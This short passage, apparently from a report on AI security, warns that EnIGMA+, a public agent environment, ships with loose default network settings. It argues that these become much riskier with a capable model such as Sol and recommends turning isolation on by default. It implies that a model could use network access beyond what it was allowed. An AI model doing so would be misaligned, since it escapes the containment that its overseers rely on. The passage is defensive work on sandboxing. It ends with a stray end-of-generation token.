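A small team using a public environment may not have comparable controls. EnIGMA+'s loose default network settings were a modest risk with the 2025 models but would be much riskier with a model as capable as Sol. Developers of open environments could turn isolation on by default, which would reduce the danger without restricting access.
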